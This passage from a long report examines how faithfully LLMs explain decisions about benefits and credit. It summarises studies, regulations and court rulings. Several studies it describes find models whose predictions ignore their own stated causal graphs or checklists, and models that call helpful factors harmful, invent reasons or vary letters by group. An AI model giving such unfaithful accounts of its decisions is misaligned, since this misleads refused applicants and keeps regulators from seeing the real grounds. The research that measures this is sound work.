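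The gains varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no detectable gain. Random variation in the answers explains part of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, the measured normalised gain was 35.6%, but even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average measure may not give enough assurance for safety-critical uses. A good average might justify showing explanations to analysts as a guide, but someone who has to defend a particular refusal needs to rerun that file with the facts changed.

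### Holding a model to its stated rules

The results of rerunning a file are easier to interpret if the model has stated beforehand the rule it will follow. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has a model draw a causal graph for a task such as predicting loan defaults. Arrows in the graph show which variables influence which others. The model also lists information it should not use, such as anything known only after the outcome.

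The researchers later give the model individual cases in new prompts without the graph and check whether its predictions are consistent with the graph. If postcode is irrelevant according to the graph, changing only the postcode should not change the prediction. A note from a debt collector should not affect a prediction that the model is supposed to make before the loan is granted, because the note would reveal the outcome.

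For university admissions and loan defaults, the graphs often had clear, testable implications, but the models' predictions frequently violated them. Predictive accuracy, unstable graphs, random variation and a lack of reminders about the graph did not fully explain the violations. This method can detect influences that the money-laundering checks would miss, because it also changes facts the model labels irrelevant. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) goes further by comparing the numerical weight a model reports for each factor with that factor's measured influence.

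A model can follow a bad graph consistently. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, a position paper that seems to draw on the same experiments, argues that this is still better than a model ignoring an attractive graph. If a lender's model uses postcode and its graph shows this, a regulator can object to the practice. An acceptable graph that has no effect on the predictions would hide from the regulator what they are actually based on.

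Many systems ask an LLM to complete a checklist before it decides, in the hope that the decision will follow from the answers. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, using tasks where a fixed rule converts the completed checklist into the decision, so every change to the checklist has one correct result. The models' decisions appeared consistent with their own checklists, but when the researchers edited the checklists, the models did not reliably update their decisions. A checklist stored in a loan file may therefore agree with the decision without having determined it. Where a fixed rule exists, the lender can avoid this problem by having ordinary software apply the rule to the answers.

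Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test an explanation by contradicting it. An example from an earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), asks whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no" because similar poles repel. The tester then adds the statement that similar poles attract and repeats the question, and the model answers "yes". The score is

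*S* = *f*(*X*) − *f*(*X* | ¬*E*)

where *X* is the question, ¬*E* is the opposite of the explanation, and *f* measures how strongly the model favours its original answer. The method can test general knowledge that appears nowhere in the prompt and that a tester therefore cannot delete.

The system also uses the score to improve explanations by showing the LLM its earlier attempts with their scores and asking for a better one. It stops when the contradiction reverses the answer or after a set number of attempts. Chuang and colleagues report higher faithfulness scores and closer agreement with human explanations on three datasets.

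A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added statement may almost contain the new answer. A model told that similar poles attract might answer "yes" simply because the prompt implies it, even if its original answer came from seeing the same question in training. Repeated revision makes this worse because it favours explanations whose opposites readily change the model's answer. As with the filter in the money-laundering system, a lender should test the final explanations with edits that the optimisation did not use.

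### Do these tests suit language models at all?

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that current faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that LLMs write about their own decisions. One reason is that identical prompts can produce different answers. LLMs can also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited fact mattered.

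Both objections are serious, but better experiments can answer them at least partly. Testers can run each version of a file several times and compare the effect of the relevant edit with the effects of trivial ones. Rastogi uses repeated questions and irrelevant sentences for this purpose. The strong effect of location supports the objection to tests without these controls.

The third objection is that deleting evidence may not remove its effect, because an LLM can rely on what it learned in training. It may still classify a review as positive after a tester removes every positive word. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can also count as a successful test, since an explanation that attributes the answer to those words would then be wrong. Their related concern about artificial texts is harder to dismiss, because an edited file may contain unnatural wording that affects the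 model in ways a real file would not. Where possible, testers should therefore use real cases that differ in one or two facts, as in the prediction study.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. If a lender has the model decide without explaining, and generates reasons only when a customer complains, those reasons may explain a slightly different decision from the one the lender made. The tests should use the same prompt and the same order of steps as the live system.

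Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether an explanation helps people act. They suggest that an LLM could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Why the LLM produced a particular argument then matters less, because the doctor can judge the argument on its merits. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and this applies fully when the LLM makes the decision. A refused applicant may spend months correcting the stated problem and then be refused again, because the first refusal had a different cause.

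## Benefit denials: correct reasons that do not help the applicant

An applicant who corrects the problem stated in a refusal can still be refused again, even if the stated reason was true, because the decision may rest on several grounds that are each sufficient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an invented family that is refused American public housing because its net assets are above the limit and it owns a home it could live in. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, received the rules and the application and had to explain the refusal. It wrote that the family's assets "exceed the permitted limit of $100,000" and cited the correct paragraph of the regulations. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it because of the home.

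Under the rules, each fact alone makes a family ineligible. eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, excludes families whose net assets exceed $100,000, adjusted yearly for inflation. It also excludes families that own a suitable home they have the right to live in and sell, with exceptions that include families offering the home for sale. Under eCFR's *§ 960.201 Eligibility*, an applicant must meet all the requirements. A useful explanation would therefore have included both steps the family needed to take, reducing its assets and putting the home on the market.

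The example differs from current practice in two ways. The asset limit has risen from $100,000 to $105,574 for 2026 and $109,797 for 2027, according to *2027 Annual Inflationary Adjustments and Passbook Rate* (2026), a notice from Indiana's housing authority, IHCDA. The federal housing department, HUD, will not enforce these asset rules at most housing agencies until 1 January 2027, according to its *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026).

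### Sufficient reasons and the covering condition

If nothing else in the application is a problem, these are the possible outcomes for the family:

| Net assets | Suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Owns one | Refuse |
| Within the limit | Owns one | Refuse |
| Above the limit | None | Refuse |
| Within the limit | None | Admit |

A set of facts is sufficient for a refusal if the system refuses whatever the other facts are. A sufficient reason, as Arunkumar uses the idea, is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any fact were dropped. The family's refusal has two such reasons, {assets} and {home}. A reason can also combine facts that are not enough alone. For example, SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, refuses applicants who are enrolled at least half-time in higher education and meet no student exemption.

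An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request and all other facts stay the same. The request must stay the same because a student who applies for one kind of grant gains nothing from learning that a different application would have succeeded.

In symbols, let *x* be the refused application, *D* the decision rule, and Δ the facts the explanation cites, leaving out any that describe the request itself. The explanation has recourse validity if *D*(*y*) = ALLOW for some application *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ. Let *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ be the sufficient reasons that remain once the request is fixed. Unless the request alone forces a refusal, the explanation has recourse validity exactly when

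Δ ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*.

In words, the changeable facts cited must include at least one from every reason.

The housing case shows why. If the explanation cites only the assets, the family will be refused however it changes them, because {home} is a sufficient reason by itself. If the explanation cites both the assets and the home, some new values for the two must lead to admission, and the last row of the table gives them. Otherwise the other facts would be enough to force a refusal, and removing the unnecessary ones would leave a sufficient reason that includes neither the assets nor the home, but no such reason exists.

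Giving one reason is enough if it is the only one, or if it shares a changeable fact with each of the others. For example, suppose a benefit excludes full-time students who work less than 20 hours a week, and also full-time students who live with their parents. A full-time student who works ten hours a week and lives at home is excluded on both grounds. An explanation that mentions only the working hours lacks recourse validity, because working more would leave the second exclusion in place. An explanation that gives the first reason in full has recourse validity, because switching to part-time study would remove both obstacles. It could still mislead the student, who might reasonably respond by working more hours instead of studying less.

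Arunkumar claims no new theory here. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved more generally that, for classifiers, the smallest sets of facts whose change can reverse a decision are the smallest sets that contain a member of every sufficient reason, and the reverse also holds. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with a case in which two features together form the only sufficient reason, so changing either one can reverse the decision. By contrast, the family has two sufficient reasons with one fact each, so it must change both facts.

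### Seven rule systems and 20 models

Arunkumar turned seven sets of real rules into programs to find out how often LLMs give explanations like Gemma's. Three sets cover US benefits: SNAP, public housing and federal student aid. The other four govern who may use a document, a code repository or a computing cluster. Each program uses five to ten features, so software could check every possible combination, at most 5,376 per system, and find all the reasons for each denial.

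This shows how common the problem could be even before an LLM writes an explanation. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the denials with several reasons have no single reason that gives recourse. The exception is a set of rules for code repositories, where any one reason is enough because all the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

Arunkumar drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. The 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and each answered every prompt it was given five times. The larger models explained only the cases with several reasons. The standard prompt contained the policy, the request and the decision, with an instruction to write two to four sentences for the audit log. The models produced 141,750 explanations across several variations of this prompt.

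Another LLM, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts that each explanation presented as reasons. The program then calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the verdict on recourse was the same for 95% of them. Most of the rest passed only with the LLM's labels, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

### Correctness does not predict usefulness

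Arunkumar used AUROC, as Jensen and colleagues did for money-laundering alerts, to measure how well a correctness score separates explanations with recourse validity from those without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The simplest correctness score is whether the explanation names a reason that the rules produced. Its AUROC was 0.93 for the small open models in denials with only one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models in denials with several.

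Requiring a complete reason didn't help. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% left the applicant without any change that would work. The share of reasons an explanation covered was a better predictor of whether it passed, at 0.73, partly because an explanation that covers every reason must pass by definition.

The number of facts cited predicted recourse about equally well (0.75), which points to a weakness in the measure, since an explanation that repeats the whole application always passes. But the frontier models did not succeed this way. They cited 3.8 to 4.9 facts on average, and citing that many at random would have given recourse in 33% to 45% of cases, far below their actual rates.

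*RGDT-Bench* (2026) measures a related property, whether a justification covers the grounds for a rule-based decision completely and consistently. Completeness and recourse do not always occur together. Arunkumar found that 23% of the explanations with recourse validity were incomplete, which is possible because one fact from each reason is enough for recourse validity. A complete explanation, in turn, may list only facts that the applicant can't change, such as immigration status or a lifetime entry on a sex-offender register. In 86% of the public-housing denials with several reasons, such facts are enough on their own to force the refusal. The applicant then needs to be told that no change will help, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' explanations include this.

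An LLM judge can also miss this problem, depending on the question it is asked. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations, with access to the policy and the case. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and these scores barely distinguished the useful explanations from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When the question was whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so an agency would have to test its judge on cases with known answers before relying on it.

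### More reasons, worse explanations

The five frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and those with 8 to 21 billion from 23% to 70%. Every group did worse as the number of independent reasons grew:

| Reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts to change |
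|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The last column gives the average size of the smallest change that works. Applicants with the most obstacles get the least reliable explanations. The bottom row covers only 34 denials, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the decline appears in every group.

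Reasoning before answering raised four open models from 40–77% to 89–99% overall. On the hardest denials, more reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two percentage points.

Removing the policy text also lowered Gemma-4-31B's score, from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An agency that sends an LLM only the application and the outcome can expect similarly poor explanations, because the model has to guess which rules applied.

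### Remedies, and whether the advice works as written

Arunkumar tried several prompts on three of the smaller models. The percentages are the share of explanations with recourse validity in denials with several reasons:

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard note for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Asks exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
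| Asks for an explanation to the applicant, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Asks for every rule behind the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Supplies the smallest change that works | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Supplies every reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Surprisingly, asking the models what the person should change made almost no difference. Having them write to the applicant helped, but mostly because the explanations could be longer. Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%. It also made the small models' explanations longer and usually less precise, with more facts irrelevant to the denial.

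Supplying every reason worked best, but it requires software that can calculate the reasons from the decision rule. An agency with such software could also list the reasons in a fixed template, much as a template could report the credit-card optimiser's results. Arunkumar concludes that agencies should build explanations of eligibility decisions from the decision rule.

Recourse validity is still a lenient standard, because it only requires that some change to the cited facts would reverse the denial. An explanation could pass by citing both the family's assets and its home, yet advise the family only to reduce its assets, even if that would not be enough. Arunkumar therefore extracted the changes that explanations proposed, applied only those changes to the application and reran the decision rule.

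When the three models had to say what should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something specific enough to test, but only 17% to 21% of all explanations proposed a change that worked. Advice from explanations with recourse validity worked in 59% to 64% of cases, compared with at most 2% for the others. When the prompt included the smallest change that would work, the success rate was 30% to 69%, so the models often failed to pass on a correct answer they had been given.

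In a broader test, 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, explained the denial to the applicant. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, while their recourse validity was 37% to 95%. The prompt asked why the request had failed, not what to do next, so part of this gap may come from explanations that proposed no specific change. Even so, the frontier models' scores of 92% to 99% do not measure how many applicants would succeed by following the advice.

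Nobody has tested these explanations on actual applicants, but Arunkumar used six small LLMs as stand-ins for readers and asked them which facts they would change. The models' choices covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials when the explanation gave one correct reason, and in 11% to 96% when it gave all of them. People may read such letters quite differently, but they also can't be expected to guess a reason the letter leaves out.

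### What single removals miss

Changing one fact at a time never reverses the family's denial, just as it wouldn't reverse the refusal of a loan applicant whose debt ratio and missed payment would each justify it. A tester who clears only the assets, and then only the home, might conclude that neither fact mattered, although both are grounds for the refusal. The removal test for money-laundering alerts has the same limitation.

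The same two runs give the right answer if the tester asks whether each fact is sufficient for the refusal, rather than whether it is necessary. A fact is necessary if changing it alone would change the decision, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the decision. When the home is removed, the family's assets are the only remaining obstacle and the refusal stands, so the assets are sufficient. The refusal also stands when the assets are removed and the home remains, so the home is sufficient too, and neither fact is necessary.

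With more than two obstacles, the tests for necessity and sufficiency need different runs. If a family has four independent obstacles, removing any one, two or three of them still leaves the application denied. To show that one obstacle is sufficient, the tester must remove the other three and check that the application is still denied.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on LLMs' own decisions. In one task, eight models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named three of the 18 client features as the most influential. The researchers then measured necessity by changing each feature alone, and sufficiency by keeping one feature and replacing the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]".

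The two tests often ranked the cited features differently. The correlation between their rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In 58% of responses, by either test, at least one feature that the model had not cited scored higher than one it had. This kind of sufficiency test also has a weakness, because a client profile with 17 unknown entries does not resemble a real one. Pawar and colleagues avoided blanks in the necessity test because missing information can affect the recommendation. Replacing the other facts with ordinary, harmless values, as in the housing table, is safer when the tester knows which values are harmless.

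### Limits of the benchmark

Arunkumar's counts give every combination of facts the same weight. In the housing rules, 2,292 of the 2,304 combinations lead to a refusal, and 2,204 of those have two or more reasons. Real applicants are not spread evenly. Most have no record on a lifetime register, for instance, so neither figure is an estimate of how often housing agencies refuse people or how many refusals have several reasons. Arunkumar also drew the 60 cases per system without weighting them by how common they are. An agency could get a realistic figure by running its own past refusals through its rules and counting the reasons.

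The programs also simplify the law. The SNAP version covers only one-person households, and the SNAP and student-aid versions rely on regulations that haven't been updated to reflect recent statutes. Arunkumar had to choose which facts an applicant can't reasonably change, and other choices would alter the number of cases in which recourse is possible.

The method mainly requires a decision rule that software can evaluate exactly. Eligibility rules often meet this requirement, but a caseworker's discretion does not, and neither does an LLM that weighs evidence and may answer differently on the next run. Calculating every reason also becomes harder as the number of facts grows, because the combinations multiply. Checking one letter is much easier, because an agency with a working rule program can change the application as the letter suggests, rerun it, and see whether the applicant would qualify.

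## Credit denials: the reasons a lender must give

An agency with clear eligibility rules can calculate every reason for a refusal. A lender's scoring model is harder to explain because it combines many facts about an applicant into a single number, and any of them may have contributed a little. Even so, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice that gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Neither "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" nor "your score was too low" is specific enough.

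### What the US notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, sets out the details in its official commentary. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once the application is complete.
- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
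- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
- If the lender uses both a scoring model and an employee's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

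The second rule makes faithfulness a legal duty. In the car-loan file, a notice that gave the missed payment in March as a reason would break this rule if the scoring program never used payment history. The fifth rule requires much less. A lender could lawfully give "debt ratio" as a reason without stating the applicant's 48% or its own 43% limit, and nothing in the commentary requires recourse validity.

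The commentary also leaves lenders some choice in how they select the reasons, so the main reason given for a refusal can lawfully depend on the method. One permitted method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who narrowly passed, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for credit history and 12 for existing debts. If people who narrowly passed average 14 and 20, the first method picks existing debts as the main reason (a shortfall of 8 points against 4). If all applicants average 25 and 22, the second picks credit history (15 against 10).

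### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendment

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to modern software. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still owe applicants accurate reasons, and circular 2023-03 dealt with the CFPB's sample notices. The CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents, on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In its notice, the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would not rely on the documents during its review. It also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require.

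The withdrawal doesn't change a lender's duties, since the circulars only interpreted rules that remain. Under Regulation B's appendix of sample forms, a lender still can't just tick the closest reason on a form if that wasn't the factor it used, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The withdrawal does change how likely the CFPB is to act against a lender that ignores this.

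A larger amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB now says that ECOA does not recognise such claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree. The amendment did not change the notice requirements or the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

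### The European position

EU law approaches the question through data protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

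The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual check. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

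Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

| | US notice | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit refusals, whether by software or a person | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output |
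| What the person receives | The principal reasons | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Main uncertainty | How to choose the principal reasons | How much detail is enough, and when trade secrets prevail | When the right starts, and how much it adds to the GDPR |

Article 86's starting date is uncertain. The Act's original timetable set it at 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that the right already applies. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until those duties begin.

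### From a score to a letter

None of these laws specifies who should write the explanation, and lenders can give the job to an LLM. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this arrangement on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk. The model did not receive the applicant's sex, age or foreign-worker status. They treated applicants with an estimated probability of 25% or more as refused.

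Applicant 18 wanted to borrow 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months, and the model estimated the risk at 70%. To find out why, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. For each fact, SHAP calculates how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added.

Suppose a typical applicant has a risk of 30%. A 48-month term alone raises it to 50%, a low account balance alone raises it to 40%, and both together raise it to 70%. The term adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. The balance adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full increase of 40 points. A fact that lowers the risk has a negative value.

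For applicant 18, the three SHAP values largest in magnitude were for the loan's length, the checking account and the credit history. The first two raised the risk and the third lowered it. The researchers gave an LLM these values, the applicant's details, the averages among accepted applicants and the risk threshold, and asked it for a response of at most 250 words.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the length of the loan was the strongest reason for the refusal, because accepted applicants borrowed for about 18 months on average. It ranked the checking account balance, between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks, second, and correctly reported that the credit history had helped. It advised the applicant to ask for a term closer to 18 months, consider borrowing less and build up the account.

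### Value, sign and rank accuracy

Van den Bulck and colleagues used three scores to compare each letter with the data behind it:

- Value accuracy is the share of stated facts that match the file, such as "48 months".
- Sign accuracy is the share of the main factors for which the letter gives the right direction, for or against the applicant.
- Rank accuracy is the share of the top three positions that the letter fills with the right factor.

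Each score is the fraction of items stated in the letter that are correct, so an omission does not count as an error. The researchers separately record whether the letter mentions all three factors.

The letter to applicant 18 scored 100% on all three. If it had said that the credit history counted against the applicant, its sign accuracy would have fallen to 2/3. If it had also put the checking account ahead of the loan's length, its rank accuracy would have been 1/3, because only the third reason would still be in the right position.

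None of the scores covers the advice. Repaying 5,096 Deutschmarks over 18 months instead of 48 would raise the monthly repayment from about 106 to 283 before interest. German Credit also records repayments as a share of income, so a shorter loan might improve one factor and worsen another. Running the random forest once with the shorter term would show the net effect, but the study doesn't report such a run.

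The letter might not satisfy US law either. Ranking factors only by the size of their effect put one that helped the applicant in third place, which left only two reasons for the refusal. If the loan amount was also a principal reason, the lender would have to say so in the notice, but this letter mentions it only as something to consider changing. A lender should rank the factors that counted against the applicant separately from those that helped.

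### Plausible falsehoods

The full test covered 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four data sets. The other three concerned Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students, with invented consequences such as a refused promotion. Five LLMs explained every case. Another LLM, Grok 4.20, extracted the claims from the letters for comparison with the data. In a manual check of 100 letters, its extraction was fully correct for 94.

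| Model | Value accuracy, German Credit | Sign accuracy, German Credit | Rank accuracy, German Credit | Sign accuracy, all data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 76.2% |

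The models mostly copied the facts correctly, but the two small ones often misstated whether a fact had helped or hurt the applicant. In 86% of all such errors, the letter gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. A typical misleading label is "critical", which is applied to Applicant 18's credit history but also to those of more than 40% of accepted applicants. GPT-4o-mini never described such labels correctly. An applicant who believed its letter might try to fix the part of their record that was helping them.

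Models also made up reasons when they had none to report. For a third of the students, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. The prompt was partly at fault, since the model had to justify an outcome using only facts that counted against it.

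### Who receives the worse letter

A model can make these errors without regard to sex or age and still give one group worse letters. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always made the prediction more favorable, but GPT-4o-mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. Because 53% of the women and 26% of the men had that much experience, only 37% of women got letters that gave the right direction for the main factor, compared with 70% of men. In German Credit, the same model tended to name the checking account as the main factor regardless of the SHAP result. It identified the main factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men.

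To find the cause, the researchers also wrote some letters with the protected characteristics hidden and others with one swapped. Telling GPT-4o-mini that young employees were older hardly changed its accuracy on the main factor (34% before, 32% after), so the error came from the rest of their profiles. Hiding the characteristics did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. For Saudi women, the share of facts GPT-4o-mini stated correctly fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

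Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly in accuracy between groups, but the content and style of their letters did differ. In 38% of its letters to non-white law-school applicants, Sonnet added that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate dropped to 10%. The reassurance is true, but it took up space in a 250-word letter. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the less important factors when Sonnet was given their race, and 28.0% when it wasn't.

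Only the two most expensive models, with protected characteristics hidden, showed no significant differences between groups. That setup is a sensible starting point for a lender, but the result doesn't prove that the letters are fair. The study used one prompt and compared groups of about 50 people, so it could easily have missed smaller differences. It also didn't test how applicants understood the letters.

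These two kinds of difference could have different consequences in US law. Misreading a short work history is a neutral error that affects more women, the kind of harm the effects test addressed. Writing a different letter because the prompt gives someone's race looks more like the different treatment that ECOA still prohibits. No court appears to have applied either the effects test or the ban on different treatment to letters written by an LLM.

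### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Even a perfect letter is only as good as the ranking behind it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard tests can disagree about which of two rankings is more faithful to the same decision. They compare three tests. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the decision it made:

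- Infidelity asks whether the importance values predict how much the score changes when the facts change. It is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the facts that the explanation names, *R*, and measures the drop, *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R*). Despite the name, lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the named facts and measures the drop, *s*(*x*) − *s*(without *R*). Higher is better.

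In their example, a model with four inputs gives a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance values to the inputs, and the last two tests use the two inputs that each explanation ranks highest:

| Importance values | Top two inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
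| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test (in bold). The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but does not show that inputs 3 and 4 can partly replace each other. Removing either one hardly matters, but removing both takes away 19 of the 20 points. The tests all measure correctly, but each is based on a different reading of what the explanation claims. Which reading is right depends on what the explanation is for, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not determine it.

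### What the notice is for

Adverse action notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender that must state its real reasons is less likely to use forbidden ones. They are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their finances or correct an error in the file.

Shanklin and colleagues apply these purposes to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give. The procedure uses a method related to SHAP to compare the refused applicant with one approved reference profile and divide the difference in score among the factors. It then gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

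The reference profile is easier to choose. An applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how they differ from someone who just qualified, and the first of the CFPB's two methods uses this comparison. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this kind of reference profile, but its published illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The letter to applicant 18 has a similar weakness because it compares the loan with the average for all accepted applicants, including those the model would have accepted at much longer terms.

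Factors that work together are harder to rank. In another of the paper's examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit limits add 4 points to an applicant's risk score (measured in log-odds), but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently:

| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo procedure | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
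|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. An LLM could describe both with the right values, directions and order, and score 100% on every measure in the narrative study. But if the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit limits, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry. Suppose the lender approves anyone less than 6 points above the reference profile, and this applicant is 9.5 points above it. Correcting the credit-limit entry alone would bring the applicant down to 5.5 and get them the loan, but correcting either named factor alone would not.

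Ranking by the second column would put the credit-limit entry on the notice, but it fails in other cases. Suppose the applicant lost 4 points if *either* factor was bad, and both were. Correcting only one would change nothing, so each would get a zero even though the applicant lost 4 points because of them. The same problem arises with the refused public-housing family, since either its assets or its home was enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want lenders to justify the ranking they use, and don't propose a replacement rule.

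The lender could at least calculate both columns before sending the notice, and rerun the model with pairs of factors corrected. Where the results disagree, it can name more than two reasons, since Regulation B sets no maximum. The applicant in this example has four, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful.

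## Bank examinations: records, samples and human reviewers

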